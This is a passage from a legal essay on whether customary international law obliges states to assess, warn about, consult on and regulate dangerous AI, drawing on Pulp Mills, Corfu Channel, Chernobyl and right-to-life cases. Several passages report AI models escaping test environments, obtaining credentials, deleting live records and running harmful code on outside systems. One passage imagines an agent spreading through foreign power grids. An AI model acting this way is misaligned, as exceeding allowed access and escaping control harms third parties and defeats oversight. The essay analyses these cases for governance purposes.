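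An order to isolate test systems would have been mild compared with those steps. The precautions were also ordinary. Anthropic acknowledged that checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring them as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The US government had a voluntary framework from June, under which developers give it access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before public release. This may help catch a dangerous product, but it does little about a test that a company runs months before release, which is where the danger arose.

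The harm would probably be the weakest part of Norway's case. In the incident Anthropic considered most damaging, the model obtained credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to the September assessment, deleted records. In another, harmful code ran on 15 outside systems. None of these accounts describes physical damage, so the 2001 articles would not help Norway. The *Tallinn Manual* requires serious adverse consequences, and a court might well find these harms too slight.

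Norway could still invoke *Corfu Channel*, but it would have to identify a right of its own that the intrusion violated. The obvious candidate is sovereignty, and governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

Before the first disclosure, then, the claim would probably fail. Disclosure changed what the American government knew. By the end of July, it knew that tests at two leading companies had spilled over into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI had reported three further incidents. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, though these may not all have been break-ins. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as its four.

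Suppose that a similar fault lets a model into a Norwegian hospital's systems in December 2026, and patients die because equipment stops working. The United States would have to show what it had done since July. It could point out that the companies reacted quickly, since Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and OpenAI also paused testing. That would be a fair answer for the first few weeks, but a poor one after testing resumed unless officials had checked that the new safeguards worked.

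The United States would no doubt repeat that it knows of no general obligation of due diligence. That reply might be enough if the December accident had only exposed some files. It would be much less persuasive when patients have died, because Norway could rely on the older duty to prevent serious physical harm without needing a special rule for cyberspace.

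## Duties to assess risks, warn and cooperate

Duties to assess a risk, warn other states about it and consult them apply before any harm occurs, while a claim over deaths in a Norwegian hospital would come too late for the patients. A state can breach these duties even if no significant harm follows. Lawyers call them procedural because they govern how a state handles a risky activity and do not forbid the activity itself.

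### Assessment before an activity begins

The leading case on assessment is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two companies to build pulp mills beside a river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina accused it of breaching a 1975 treaty on the river. Reading the treaty in light of later state practice, the Court held that impact assessment had gained so much acceptance that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". The requirement applied where a proposed industrial activity might have a significant adverse impact across a border, particularly on a shared resource. A state that skipped the assessment would not have exercised due diligence.

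The Court widened the duty in two joined cases about another river, the San Juan. In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), it held that the principle covers proposed activities generally and is not limited to industry. It also set out the order in which a state must act:

1. Before the activity starts, the state must find out whether it carries a risk of significant cross-border harm.
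2. If it does, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the potentially affected state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River to make it easier to navigate. A 2006 study had predicted no significant effect on the branch of the river that runs through Costa Rica, and experts for both sides later agreed, so Nicaragua did not need to go beyond a preliminary assessment. Costa Rica had built a road that followed the river for 108 kilometres, in places five metres from the bank. It told the Court that it had made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one. Its later studies did not count, because they examined the effects of stretches it had already built.

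The Court therefore held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road, although Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm. A government could likewise complain about an unassessed AI model before any disaster. Nicaragua won a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully, but no compensation.

The Court did not survey state practice in either judgment, although there was plenty of it. In its commentary on the articles on preventing transboundary harm, the International Law Commission (2001) traces legal duties of impact assessment to American law in the 1970s and a European directive of 1985, and counts about 70 developing countries with some legislation of this kind. The governments' statements in court are better evidence of acceptance as law than these statutes. Uruguay accepted that it had to assess the mill, and Costa Rica broadly agreed that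 general international law contains such a duty, although both had an interest in denying it.

### Whether testing a model is the same kind of act

Tests of an AI model before release usually measure what the model can do, such as whether it gives accurate help with growing a virus. The results are not an impact assessment by themselves, because the harm depends on who uses the model and what safeguards stand in their way. An assessment of a pulp mill, by contrast, predicts what the mill's waste will do to a particular river. According to the International Law Commission, an assessment is meaningful only if it relates the risk to the harm that could result. Testers would therefore also have to ask how many people could exploit the capability, what else those people would need, and what could happen in other countries.

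The Court's 2025 climate opinion makes the comparison easier. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* explains that states must assess the possible climate effects of individual activities, including downstream effects. Two judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, took this to mean that a government deciding whether to license fossil fuel production must consider the effects of burning the fuel. Much of an oil field's damage to the climate occurs after the oil is sold, and much of a model's damage would also occur through its users. But nearly all buyers of oil burn it, while very few users of a model would try to make a pathogen. This makes the model's risk harder to estimate, but it is not a reason to skip the assessment.

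Foster also reports that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess risks. A host government that left all knowledge of dangerous capabilities to its AI companies would probably fall short of due diligence.

The duty to assess can apply to AI even though nobody had AI in mind when it developed. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) define the activities they cover by risk rather than by a list, partly because fast-changing technology would soon have made a list out of date. However, the articles cover only harm caused through physical consequences, and the Court's 2015 formula refers to the environment of another state. Lawyers can argue for a somewhat broader duty because, according to the commentary, an assessment should cover effects on people and property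 as well as the environment. The case for a duty to assess is therefore fairly good where a model could contribute to an epidemic or a dam failure, but poor where it could only expose data.

The timing requirement is harder to apply to AI. An assessment must come before the project, which for a road means before construction. An AI developer trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and then releases it, and each step can create a different danger. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so an assessment made just before release would have come too late. The Court's reasoning suggests that each step should be assessed before it creates a serious risk abroad. Before a hacking test, for example, officials would check how well the test system is isolated, and before a developer publishes a model's weights, they would consider how the model could be misused. No court has yet applied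 the duty in this way.

In *Pulp Mills*, the Court added that a state must monitor a project's effects after operations begin, if necessary for as long as the project lasts. A government can require a company that runs a model on its own servers to do this monitoring. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer see most of the model's uses, so the assessment before publication has to be more careful.

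### Who decides what the assessment contains

General international law does not prescribe the content of an assessment. The International Court of Justice left each state to decide the content in its own legislation or permit process, taking into account the size and nature of the project, its likely impact and the need for due diligence. Argentina had relied on the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that lists nine things an assessment must contain, including reasonable alternatives to the project, but neither Argentina nor Uruguay had joined it. The Court also found that none of the texts Argentina had cited obliged Uruguay to consult the people living along the river, although Uruguay had done so.

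The United States could therefore choose different tests from China's, and neither could complain merely because the other used an unfamiliar benchmark. But the assessment must be objective and must consider harm abroad, so a study limited to a model's effects on American consumers would not be enough.

National law also cannot remove the duty. Costa Rica had declared an emergency under its own law because of a border dispute with Nicaragua, and argued that this exempted the road from assessment. The International Court of Justice replied that domestic law may determine what an assessment contains, but not whether the state must make one. It left open whether international law has an emergency exemption, since Costa Rica had not shown a real emergency. The road was going to take years to build, and the decree came after work had begun. A government that skipped an assessment to keep its companies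 ahead of foreign competitors would have an even weaker excuse.

Companies may do the testing themselves. The International Law Commission notes that operators normally carry out assessments under state guidelines, but it presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate the results and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A developer's safety report would probably not satisfy the duty if no official examined it. The voluntary American framework for government access to models before release comes closer to satisfying it, but whether it suffices depends on what officials examine, whether they consider effects on other countries, and what happens if a company declines to take part.

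### Notice of a planned activity

A state may have to notify others of an activity it plans to allow, or of an accident that is already happening. In *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022), a case about a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile, the International Court of Justice confirmed that customary law requires each country to notify and consult the other about any planned activity that risks causing it significant harm.

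Chile argued for a broader duty, under which Bolivia had to share information about any planned measure that might affect the river, whether for better or worse. It cited an article in a 1997 UN treaty on watercourses. The Court found no reference in the International Law Commission's commentary on the draft of that article to state practice or court decisions that could suggest a customary rule. It found no other sufficient evidence of such a rule and rejected Chile's argument.

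Chile also lost on the facts. It had asked Bolivia for information about plans for a fish farm, a weir and a bottling plant, and later about ten houses and a military post. Bolivia refused, but it never built the first three projects, nobody ever lived in the houses, and Chile did not allege that any of the projects risked harming it.

By the same reasoning, a state that asks the United States or China for details of every large training run has no customary right to an answer. To have one, it would have to identify a model or practice that risks significant harm in its own territory. This is hard because the developer holds most of the evidence.

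The 2001 articles contain a fuller procedure. Under Article 8, the state where the activity is planned must send its assessment, with the available technical information, to the states likely to be affected. It must then wait up to six months for their response before it decides whether to authorise the activity. Under Article 9, any of the states concerned may request consultations, and all of them must look for an acceptable solution in good faith. If they find none, the first state may still authorise the activity, but it must take the others' interests into account.

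The Court's formula requires notice and consultation but not a six-month wait. A host government would resist such a wait for AI, since a developer may release several models in that time. The duty to consult about a serious risk is customary law, but the six-month wait is best treated as a proposal.

Deciding whom to notify is also harder for a model than for a road beside a river. A model that could help cause a pandemic threatens practically every country, and a detailed notice to all of them might leak to people who would misuse it. Article 14 partly solves this by letting a state withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though the state must still provide as much as it can. According to the International Law Commission, this includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. A government could thus warn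 that a model gives dangerous help with a class of viruses without revealing the prompts or the model's weights.

In 2015 the Court did not examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua about the road, because Costa Rica had not carried out the assessment that must come before notification. A state that never assesses its AI models may therefore breach the duty to assess but avoid a ruling on the duty to notify. A complaining state would do best to build its case on the missing assessment.

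### Warning of an emergency, and the example of Chernobyl

In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state to notify those likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" and to give them all relevant information it has. According to the commentary, "without delay" means immediately upon learning of the emergency. The idea goes back at least to *Corfu Channel*, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships of mines in its waters.

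On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded and sent radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. By the end of September, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Law Commission notes that Article 5 specifies the data a government must send, including the time and place of the accident, its cause, the characteristics of the release and the weather conditions that will carry it.

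One reading is that the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident created a new duty. Governments would probably not have rushed to create a duty that already bound them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had until then offered only voluntary guidelines on the subject. Several governments criticised the Soviet Union's delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident, but none brought an international claim over it.

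The Convention may instead have confirmed a duty that already existed. *Corfu Channel* was 37 years old by then, and states may have agreed so quickly because few disputed the principle. They still needed a treaty to settle whom to call and what to report. The absence of claims against the Soviet Union is also weak evidence that its silence was lawful, since states had little prospect of bringing it before an international court.

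We cannot decide between these readings from the Convention's text alone. The second is more convincing for the basic duty to warn of a known and imminent physical danger, because a radioactive cloud drifting towards a neighbour resembles the minefield in the path of ships in *Corfu Channel*. The first is better for the detailed list of data, which no government could have derived from that case.

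Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and spreads through the control systems of foreign power companies, and officials in the host state learn of it but tell nobody. If the 1986 Convention created a new duty to warn after Chernobyl, their silence breaches no separate duty to warn until states conclude a similar convention on AI. The injured states would have to rely on the general duty of prevention and show that the silence contributed to the damage. If the 1986 Convention confirmed an existing duty, the host state is in breach from the day its officials learn of the escape, and an AI convention would only settle the details.

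The argument for an existing duty is the stronger one here because a long blackout endangers lives. It would be much weaker if the agent had only copied customer records, since neither mines nor radiation is a good precedent for that kind of harm.

In the 2026 incidents, the companies found out before governments did, and a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Article 5 of the 2001 articles calls for suitable monitoring mechanisms. Article 16 calls for contingency plans, which the commentary says should include early warning systems. Customary law does not require a particular reporting law for AI companies, but a host state without monitoring or early warning arrangements could hardly excuse a failure to warn by saying it did not know.

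Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, regard the duty to warn as well established for the state where the harm originates, but only as emerging for third states that know of the danger, such as a country whose tracking network shows that two other countries' satellites may collide. If British government testers found that an American AI model could disable Indian hospitals, existing custom probably would not oblige Britain to tell India.

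### Why custom contains no 72-hour deadline

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, wants states to report AI incidents within 72 hours, but customary law contains no such limit. Article 17 doesn't specify a number of hours, and even the 1986 Convention, which states negotiated in response to a dangerous delay, requires notice "forthwith" rather than by a fixed deadline. National laws do set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but these generally cover companies' reports to their own authorities and have little bearing on what one state owes another.

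A fixed limit could also be more lenient than the existing duty. If officials learn on Monday morning that an AI agent is about to shut down foreign hospitals and warn no one until Thursday morning, they meet a 72-hour limit but have not warned "without delay". But it may take weeks to establish that a minor fault has affected another country at all. "Without delay" can accommodate both cases, though it leaves more room for dispute afterwards about whether the government acted quickly enough.

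### What the duty to cooperate requires

In its climate opinion, the Court recognised a customary duty to cooperate to protect the environment, alongside the duty of prevention. According to Foster, cooperation must be "sustained and continuous", and states must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. They must work towards concrete targets for cutting emissions, or a method for determining each state's contribution, but they don't have to conclude a treaty. The demands on each state vary with its capabilities.

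The duty also binds states outside the climate treaties. The Court suggested that such a state may be able to comply by cooperating with the treaty parties in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary obligations. Foster wonders whether this reverses the usual burden of proof. Even if it does, the reversal would be hard to invoke against a state that hosts AI developers, because no comparable AI treaties exist to measure its conduct against.

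This duty probably does not extend beyond the environment. The Court recognised it for environmental protection and, as Foster reports, considered it all the more vital where states can only protect a shared resource, such as the climate system, by cooperating closely. It had said much the same about shared rivers. AI is not a shared resource, so this reason does not apply to it directly. Supporters of a wider duty can reply that no single state could contain an engineered pandemic or a self-spreading agent either. They can add that the Court also drew on the UN Charter and on the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which refers to a duty to cooperate in the various spheres of international relations. But a judge could hardly derive from such general wording what a government must do about a language model.

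The duty to consult about a particular risk is more likely to apply to AI, because a risk of significant harm to another state triggers it. McIntyre observes in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that in *Pulp Mills* the Court linked notification of new projects to due diligence in preventing significant cross-border harm. If the duty of prevention covers physical harm from AI, the duty to consult about a serious risk of such harm should apply too.

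Suppose Kenya sends the United States test results showing that an American model can take over the equipment that runs Kenya's power grid, and asks for consultations. If the United States never replies, it has probably breached its duty to consult. It would also be in breach if it held meetings but refused from the start to consider any change. On this point the International Law Commission relies on the *Lake Lanoux* award of 1957, in which a tribunal deciding a dispute between France and Spain held that consultations must be genuine and not "mere formalities".

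The United States would not be in breach merely because it rejected Kenya's request to withdraw the model. It could examine the test results, explain its safeguards, offer to help protect the grid and still disagree about withdrawal. It also would not have to hand over the model's weights, join a treaty or pause AI development.

Even if Kenya proved a breach and found a court with jurisdiction, it might not get the model withdrawn. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under the treaty by issuing permits without first informing the joint river commission and by approving preliminary construction work before negotiations with Argentina were over. But Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, so the Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, which continued to operate.

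## Whether precaution and the right to life require states to regulate AI

A government that has assessed a dangerous model, warned other states and consulted them may still let the developer go ahead. Some lawyers think international law already demands more where the possible harm is human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI development now, although nobody can say how likely extinction is. They combine the right to life with precaution, the idea from environmental law that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off action against a grave threat. Their argument has four premises:

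1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds every state.
2. It covers threats of unknown probability if the harm could be irreversible, and it applies outside environmental law.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from such threats, including threats that come from private companies.
4. This obligation also protects people in other countries.

Druzin and his colleagues leave open what form the regulation should take.

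### Whether precaution is already law

The usual wording of precaution comes from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

Lawyers who regard precaution as custom often rely on *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). It concerned states that sponsor companies to look for minerals on the deep seabed. The chamber observed that more and more treaties contained the precautionary approach and that this had "initiated a trend" towards making it customary law, but it did not find that the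 approach was already custom. It did hold, more narrowly, that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's duty of due diligence. Such a state breaches that duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice listed precaution among several "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying other rules, rather than declaring the trend complete. It held that prevention and cooperation were customary duties, so it very likely chose the different label for precaution deliberately. The Court did agree with the chamber that precaution is part of due diligence, and it added that states should not delay preventive action because the science is uncertain. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, considers that the opinion embraced precaution with "thoroughness and care".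 That fairly describes how precaution now affects the duty of prevention, but the Court did not recognise a separate duty of precaution.

Trade tribunals have been more reluctant to recognise precaution as customary law. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Communities argued that precaution was a customary rule or at least a general principle of law. The United States replied that it was only an "approach", and Canada called it an emerging principle. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle the question, observing that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited an authoritative formulation. In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops found that the legal debate continued and that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. Druzin and colleagues cite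 both decisions fairly. The decisions are old, but neither the 2011 opinion nor the climate opinion provided the authoritative recognition that the 2006 panel found lacking.

### Why a general principle needs different proof

Calling precaution a general principle avoids the two-part test for custom, but general principles have their own test. Under the International Law Commission's 2023 draft conclusions, a lawyer must show that a principle is common to the various legal systems of the world and then that it is suitable for relations between states. The first step requires comparing national laws across regions and legal traditions. The Commission also accepts that some general principles may form within international law itself, if the community of nations recognises them as intrinsic to that system. Several governments doubt that this second category exists.

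This route is attractive in the case of AI because it doesn't require evidence that governments regulate AI out of a sense of international obligation. But the United Arab Emirates warned against this kind of shortcut in the UN's legal committee.

Most of the evidence that Druzin and colleagues offer supports precaution as custom, the other source of law. They cite the 2011 "trend" towards custom, a textbook that sees a strong argument for a customary principle, and a 1997 article that treated precaution as already custom. They also mention that the United States and the European Union have adopted precaution in their own law, but that is far from a survey of the world's legal systems.

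A proper survey would have to include countries such as Brazil, China, India and Nigeria, and check whether their courts apply precaution to dangerous technology in general or only in particular fields such as pollution and medicines. The results might be mixed, as they are in American law. A drug company must prove that a new medicine is safe before selling it. But in 1980 the Supreme Court set aside a stricter workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the regulator had not first found a significant risk. Precaution in American law therefore looks more like a choice Congress makes field by field than a principle of the whole legal system.

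The premise that precaution is a general principle is therefore unproven. Until someone does the comparative work, it is safer to treat precaution as part of due diligence.

### From environmental damage to human extinction

Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree on, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose very existence scientists dispute. They put extinction from AI in the last group and argue that precaution covers it. The 2011 seabed opinion gives them some support, since it required only plausible indications of a risk, and a risk can be plausible while experts disagree about it. The warnings of the UN's scientific panel on AI also make it harder for a government to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

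Applying precaution outside environmental law is more difficult. Druzin and his colleagues point to treaties on toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and to a WTO agreement that lets states adopt provisional food safety measures when the evidence is insufficient. They add that environmental law has always aimed to protect people. The Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns, and a 1972 UN declaration linked the human environment to the right to life.

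These examples show that governments sometimes extend precaution to human health. But each treaty has its own conditions and binds only its parties, so the examples may equally suggest that precaution applies outside the environment only where governments have agreed to it. The ITLOS chamber noted that Principle 15 is limited to measures against environmental degradation. Arie Trouwborst, whom Druzin and his colleagues cite as an opposing view, concluded in 2007 that precaution in general international law was restricted to the environment.

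Principle 15 removes an excuse for delay but does not specify what a state must do. Druzin and colleagues discuss a weaker reading, on which precaution justifies regulation but does not require it. In a 2001 case about asbestos, for example, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may base health policy on a respected minority scientific opinion. If India banned an American AI model and the United States challenged the ban under trade law, India might make a similar defence. That would not mean the United States had been obliged to ban the model.

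The most demanding reading of precaution would make developers prove their models are safe before release. Druzin and his colleagues find this logical, because developers hold most of the relevant information, but they admit that it lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help interpret the River Uruguay treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

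### What the right to life requires

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the right to life, as do the main European, American and African human rights treaties. The right forbids states to kill arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from dangers that others create. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act.

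Druzin and colleagues explain that the court's case law requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Human rights treaties, like custom, place no duties directly on AI companies, but a government may breach the Covenant by failing to supervise a reckless developer.

In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, took the view that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, through reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on them. The Committee also said that a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. It endorsed precaution only in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

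Druzin and his colleagues extend this passage to any large and uncertain threat to life. They reason that the right would be ineffective if states did not have to act until the last minute. Yuval Shany, the General Comment's lead author, compared waiting that long to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The International Court of Justice has since given their argument a little more support by observing in its climate opinion that human rights "are not limited to specific fields of activity".

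*Billy v. Australia* (2022) gives limited support to the argument that the right to life requires states to regulate AI. The UN Human Rights Committee considered how rising seas might threaten the lives of Torres Strait islanders over the next 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could defend its inaction on AI in the same way. The defence would be less convincing where the danger is loss of control, since people might not be able to correct the mistake later.

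### Treaty duties and customary duties

General Comment 36 interprets the Covenant, which the United States ratified in 1992. China, the other main host state, signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it and is not bound by it. A claim that China must protect life from AI therefore depends largely on custom.

Druzin and colleagues argue that universal recognition of the right to life makes it customary law. Their argument is convincing for the ban on arbitrary killing, which practically every government accepts, but much less so for the detailed duties that courts and committees have since derived from the right. The members of the Human Rights Committee are independent experts, so their interpretations of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights are not state practice. The International Court of Justice gives these interpretations great weight when it applies the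 Covenant, but a lawyer who wants to use them against China, which has not ratified the Covenant, must also show that states generally follow them and accept them as law.

Most participants in the climate proceedings who discussed human rights thought that human rights law itself imposed duties concerning climate change, though some denied this. But climate change is a far better documented danger than extinction from AI. The customary right to life probably includes some duty to protect people from known dangers, but the evidence does not show that it includes a precautionary duty to regulate a new technology.

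### Whether the right to life protects people abroad

Druzin and colleagues report that, in a 2017 advisory opinion requested by Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities in their territory or under their control. On this broad view of jurisdiction, control over the source of the harm is enough. If a company in California carelessly released a model that caused deaths in Peru, the victims could fall within American jurisdiction even though no American official had any power over them.

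In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other states. The court rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. It accepted that states control the sources of emissions on their territory and that emissions affect people elsewhere, but held that the 32 other states had no jurisdiction over the applicants. Otherwise, it reasoned, almost anyone in the world could bring a claim, and states could not predict how far their duties extended. The same reasoning would exclude most foreign victims of an AI model used worldwide.

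Neither decision binds the United States or China, which have not joined the European or the American convention. The Human Rights Committee's reading of the UN Covenant is closer to the Inter-American view. In General Comment 36, the Committee extended the duty to activities, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. The United States objected during drafting. It relies on Article 2 of the Covenant, under which a state owes the rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and argues that both conditions must be met.

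There is no settled customary rule that the right to life protects people abroad from a state's private companies, because two regional courts differ widely on the question and the main host state opposes such a rule.

This gap matters less to the argument about extinction than it may seem to, because a system that could kill everyone would also kill the people who live in the host state, and that state must protect them whether or not the Covenant also covers people abroad. The Covenant's reach abroad matters more for smaller disasters, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals in another country. In those cases, the duty of prevention is the better basis for a claim because states owe it directly to one another.

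### Abungu's case against the United States

Cecil Abungu makes a narrower argument, under which the United States may be breaching Article 6 of the Covenant by failing to regulate AI development seriously. The argument doesn't need precaution to be a general principle. It applies the Covenant to one state and has three parts:

1. The danger is foreseeable to the American government. A White House research plan of 2023 named "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at intellectual work in general, among the long-term risks.
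2. The government could do something about it, since rules on licensing, security and supervision are within its power.
3. It has not taken serious steps of this kind, and the Covenant can be violated before anyone dies.

Citing the White House plan is clever, because a government can hardly call a danger unforeseeable after describing it in its own document. But one sentence in a research plan proves only that officials were aware of a possibility, not that they knew of a particular system that threatened life. Abungu thinks the argument could also meet the European Court's stricter test for threats against individuals, which requires that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk, and suggests that the release of ChatGPT was enough to make the risk real. That is the weakest part of the case, since ChatGPT made AGI easier to imagine but did not put anyone's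 life in immediate danger. The UN panel's warnings and the break-ins of 2026 would be better evidence today, although the break-ins did not threaten lives either.

Complainants would also find it harder to claim that the government has done nothing, now that it has held back new models and set up its voluntary framework for access before release. They would have to argue that occasional intervention and voluntary access are not an adequate system of supervision, which is reasonable but less clear-cut.

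Individuals cannot bring this complaint to the Human Rights Committee because the United States has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints. Another state could bring it if that state, like the United States, had accepted the Committee's role in disputes between states. Abungu concedes that the Committee could only make recommendations, which the United States might ignore, but expects international embarrassment to have some effect.

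### Objections and replies

Critics of the precautionary argument say that nobody knows how likely extinction is. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulators should discount the danger because it is unlikely and wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution exists for exactly this situation, and that conclusive proof may arrive too late to be useful. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who said on behalf of small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (2025) similarly argues that even a low probability of enormous harm from AGI is a significant risk.

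This reply defeats a demand for certainty, but some evidence is still needed. Otherwise a state would have to act against every disaster anyone could imagine. Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of precaution, has warned that a strong version of it would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries some risk. For AI, this objection is more serious against a complete ban than against a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities, because tests produce the evidence that both sides say is missing.

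The lack of state practice is a greater problem. Druzin and his colleagues report that existing AI laws do not deal with extinction and that the human rights system has yet to consider it. They present this as a gap for the law to fill, but it is also a sign that governments do not believe they already have a duty to regulate this risk. Their implicit answer is to rely on old, general rules. That works less well here than for the duty of prevention, because the general principle of precaution is itself in dispute.

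Governments also do not agree that human rights should be the basis for governing AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined statements from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which nearly 170 states attended in Geneva in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights. This omission is not evidence that these governments accept legal duties, though it does not amount to denying them.

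Other critics argue that regulation might delay benefits such as new medicines and economic growth. McGinnis regards these benefits as certain and contrasts them with a danger on which there is no consensus. Druzin and colleagues answer that Principle 15 calls for cost-effective measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a danger, and that it does not require a state to show that the benefits of acting exceed the costs. They also cite Sunstein, who accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

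The answer is good but incomplete, because the right to life can also count against restricting AI. If AI helps doctors cure diseases, slowing it down also leads to deaths. A 2021 UNESCO recommendation encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life. A government that had to weigh lives on both sides could defend isolating dangerous tests much more easily than halting all frontier research.

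### The duty that remains

Even if a court rejected the claim that precaution is a general principle and held that the right to life does not protect people abroad, every state would still have its customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states, and precaution would affect how a court applied that duty. China, for example, could not ignore credible test results showing that a domestic model might help cause a pandemic merely because its scientists disagreed about the odds. It would have to investigate and take measures proportionate to the danger. The doubts about harm without physical consequences and about using environmental precedents for AI would remain.

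The United States would have this duty too. As a party to the Covenant, it would also have to protect people on its territory from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those that AI companies create. For a danger as grave as loss of control, this would probably require laws that let officials supervise developers and stop an unsafe test or release.

Neither country would have to prohibit frontier AI, make developers prove that a model is safe, or require a licence for every large training run. A state could choose any of these measures, and precaution might help it defend the choice against a trade complaint.

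## Limits on what states themselves may do with AI

A government can break international law through its own use of AI, even if it has no duty to license AI developers. When its army or intelligence agency uses an AI system, that use is an act of the state. Customary law is firmest here because the main rules cover what a state does to others, whatever tool it uses.

In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that the UN Charter's rules on the use of force apply "regardless of the weapons employed" and that the law of armed conflict covers future weapons as well as past ones. Most of that law was older than the atomic bomb, but no government argued that the bomb was exempt because it was new. The United States, Russia and Britain all accepted that the law of armed conflict governed their nuclear weapons, and an army that uses AI has no better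 claim to an exemption.

### Force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. In the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the ban is also customary law. Nicaragua and the United States agreed on this, but the shared view of two states cannot establish custom, so the Court looked for other evidence. It found some in governments' support for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations. A state may still use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence against an armed attack, or force that the Security Council has authorised.

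Governments generally judge a cyber operation by its effects. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey of positions that NATO members have published, individually or through the EU. These members treat an operation as a use of force if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional attack, and downed aircraft are a recurring example. If an air force's AI agent disabled a neighbour's air traffic control and two airliners collided, the ban on the use of force would apply as it would to a missile strike.

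Automatic retaliation can hit the wrong target. Suppose a state's defensive AI system detects an attack on a power grid and immediately destroys the computers it seems to come from, but the attackers had hacked those computers, which belong to a hospital in a third country. The state would have to show that its response was necessary and proportionate, and it could not excuse itself by saying that the software had made the choice.

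A state can also break the ban on force by helping others to fight. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that arming and training rebels involved the threat or use of force, but that merely funding them did not. Giving rebels an AI system for sabotaging power stations and teaching them to use it would be much closer to arming and training than to funding.

### Coercive intervention

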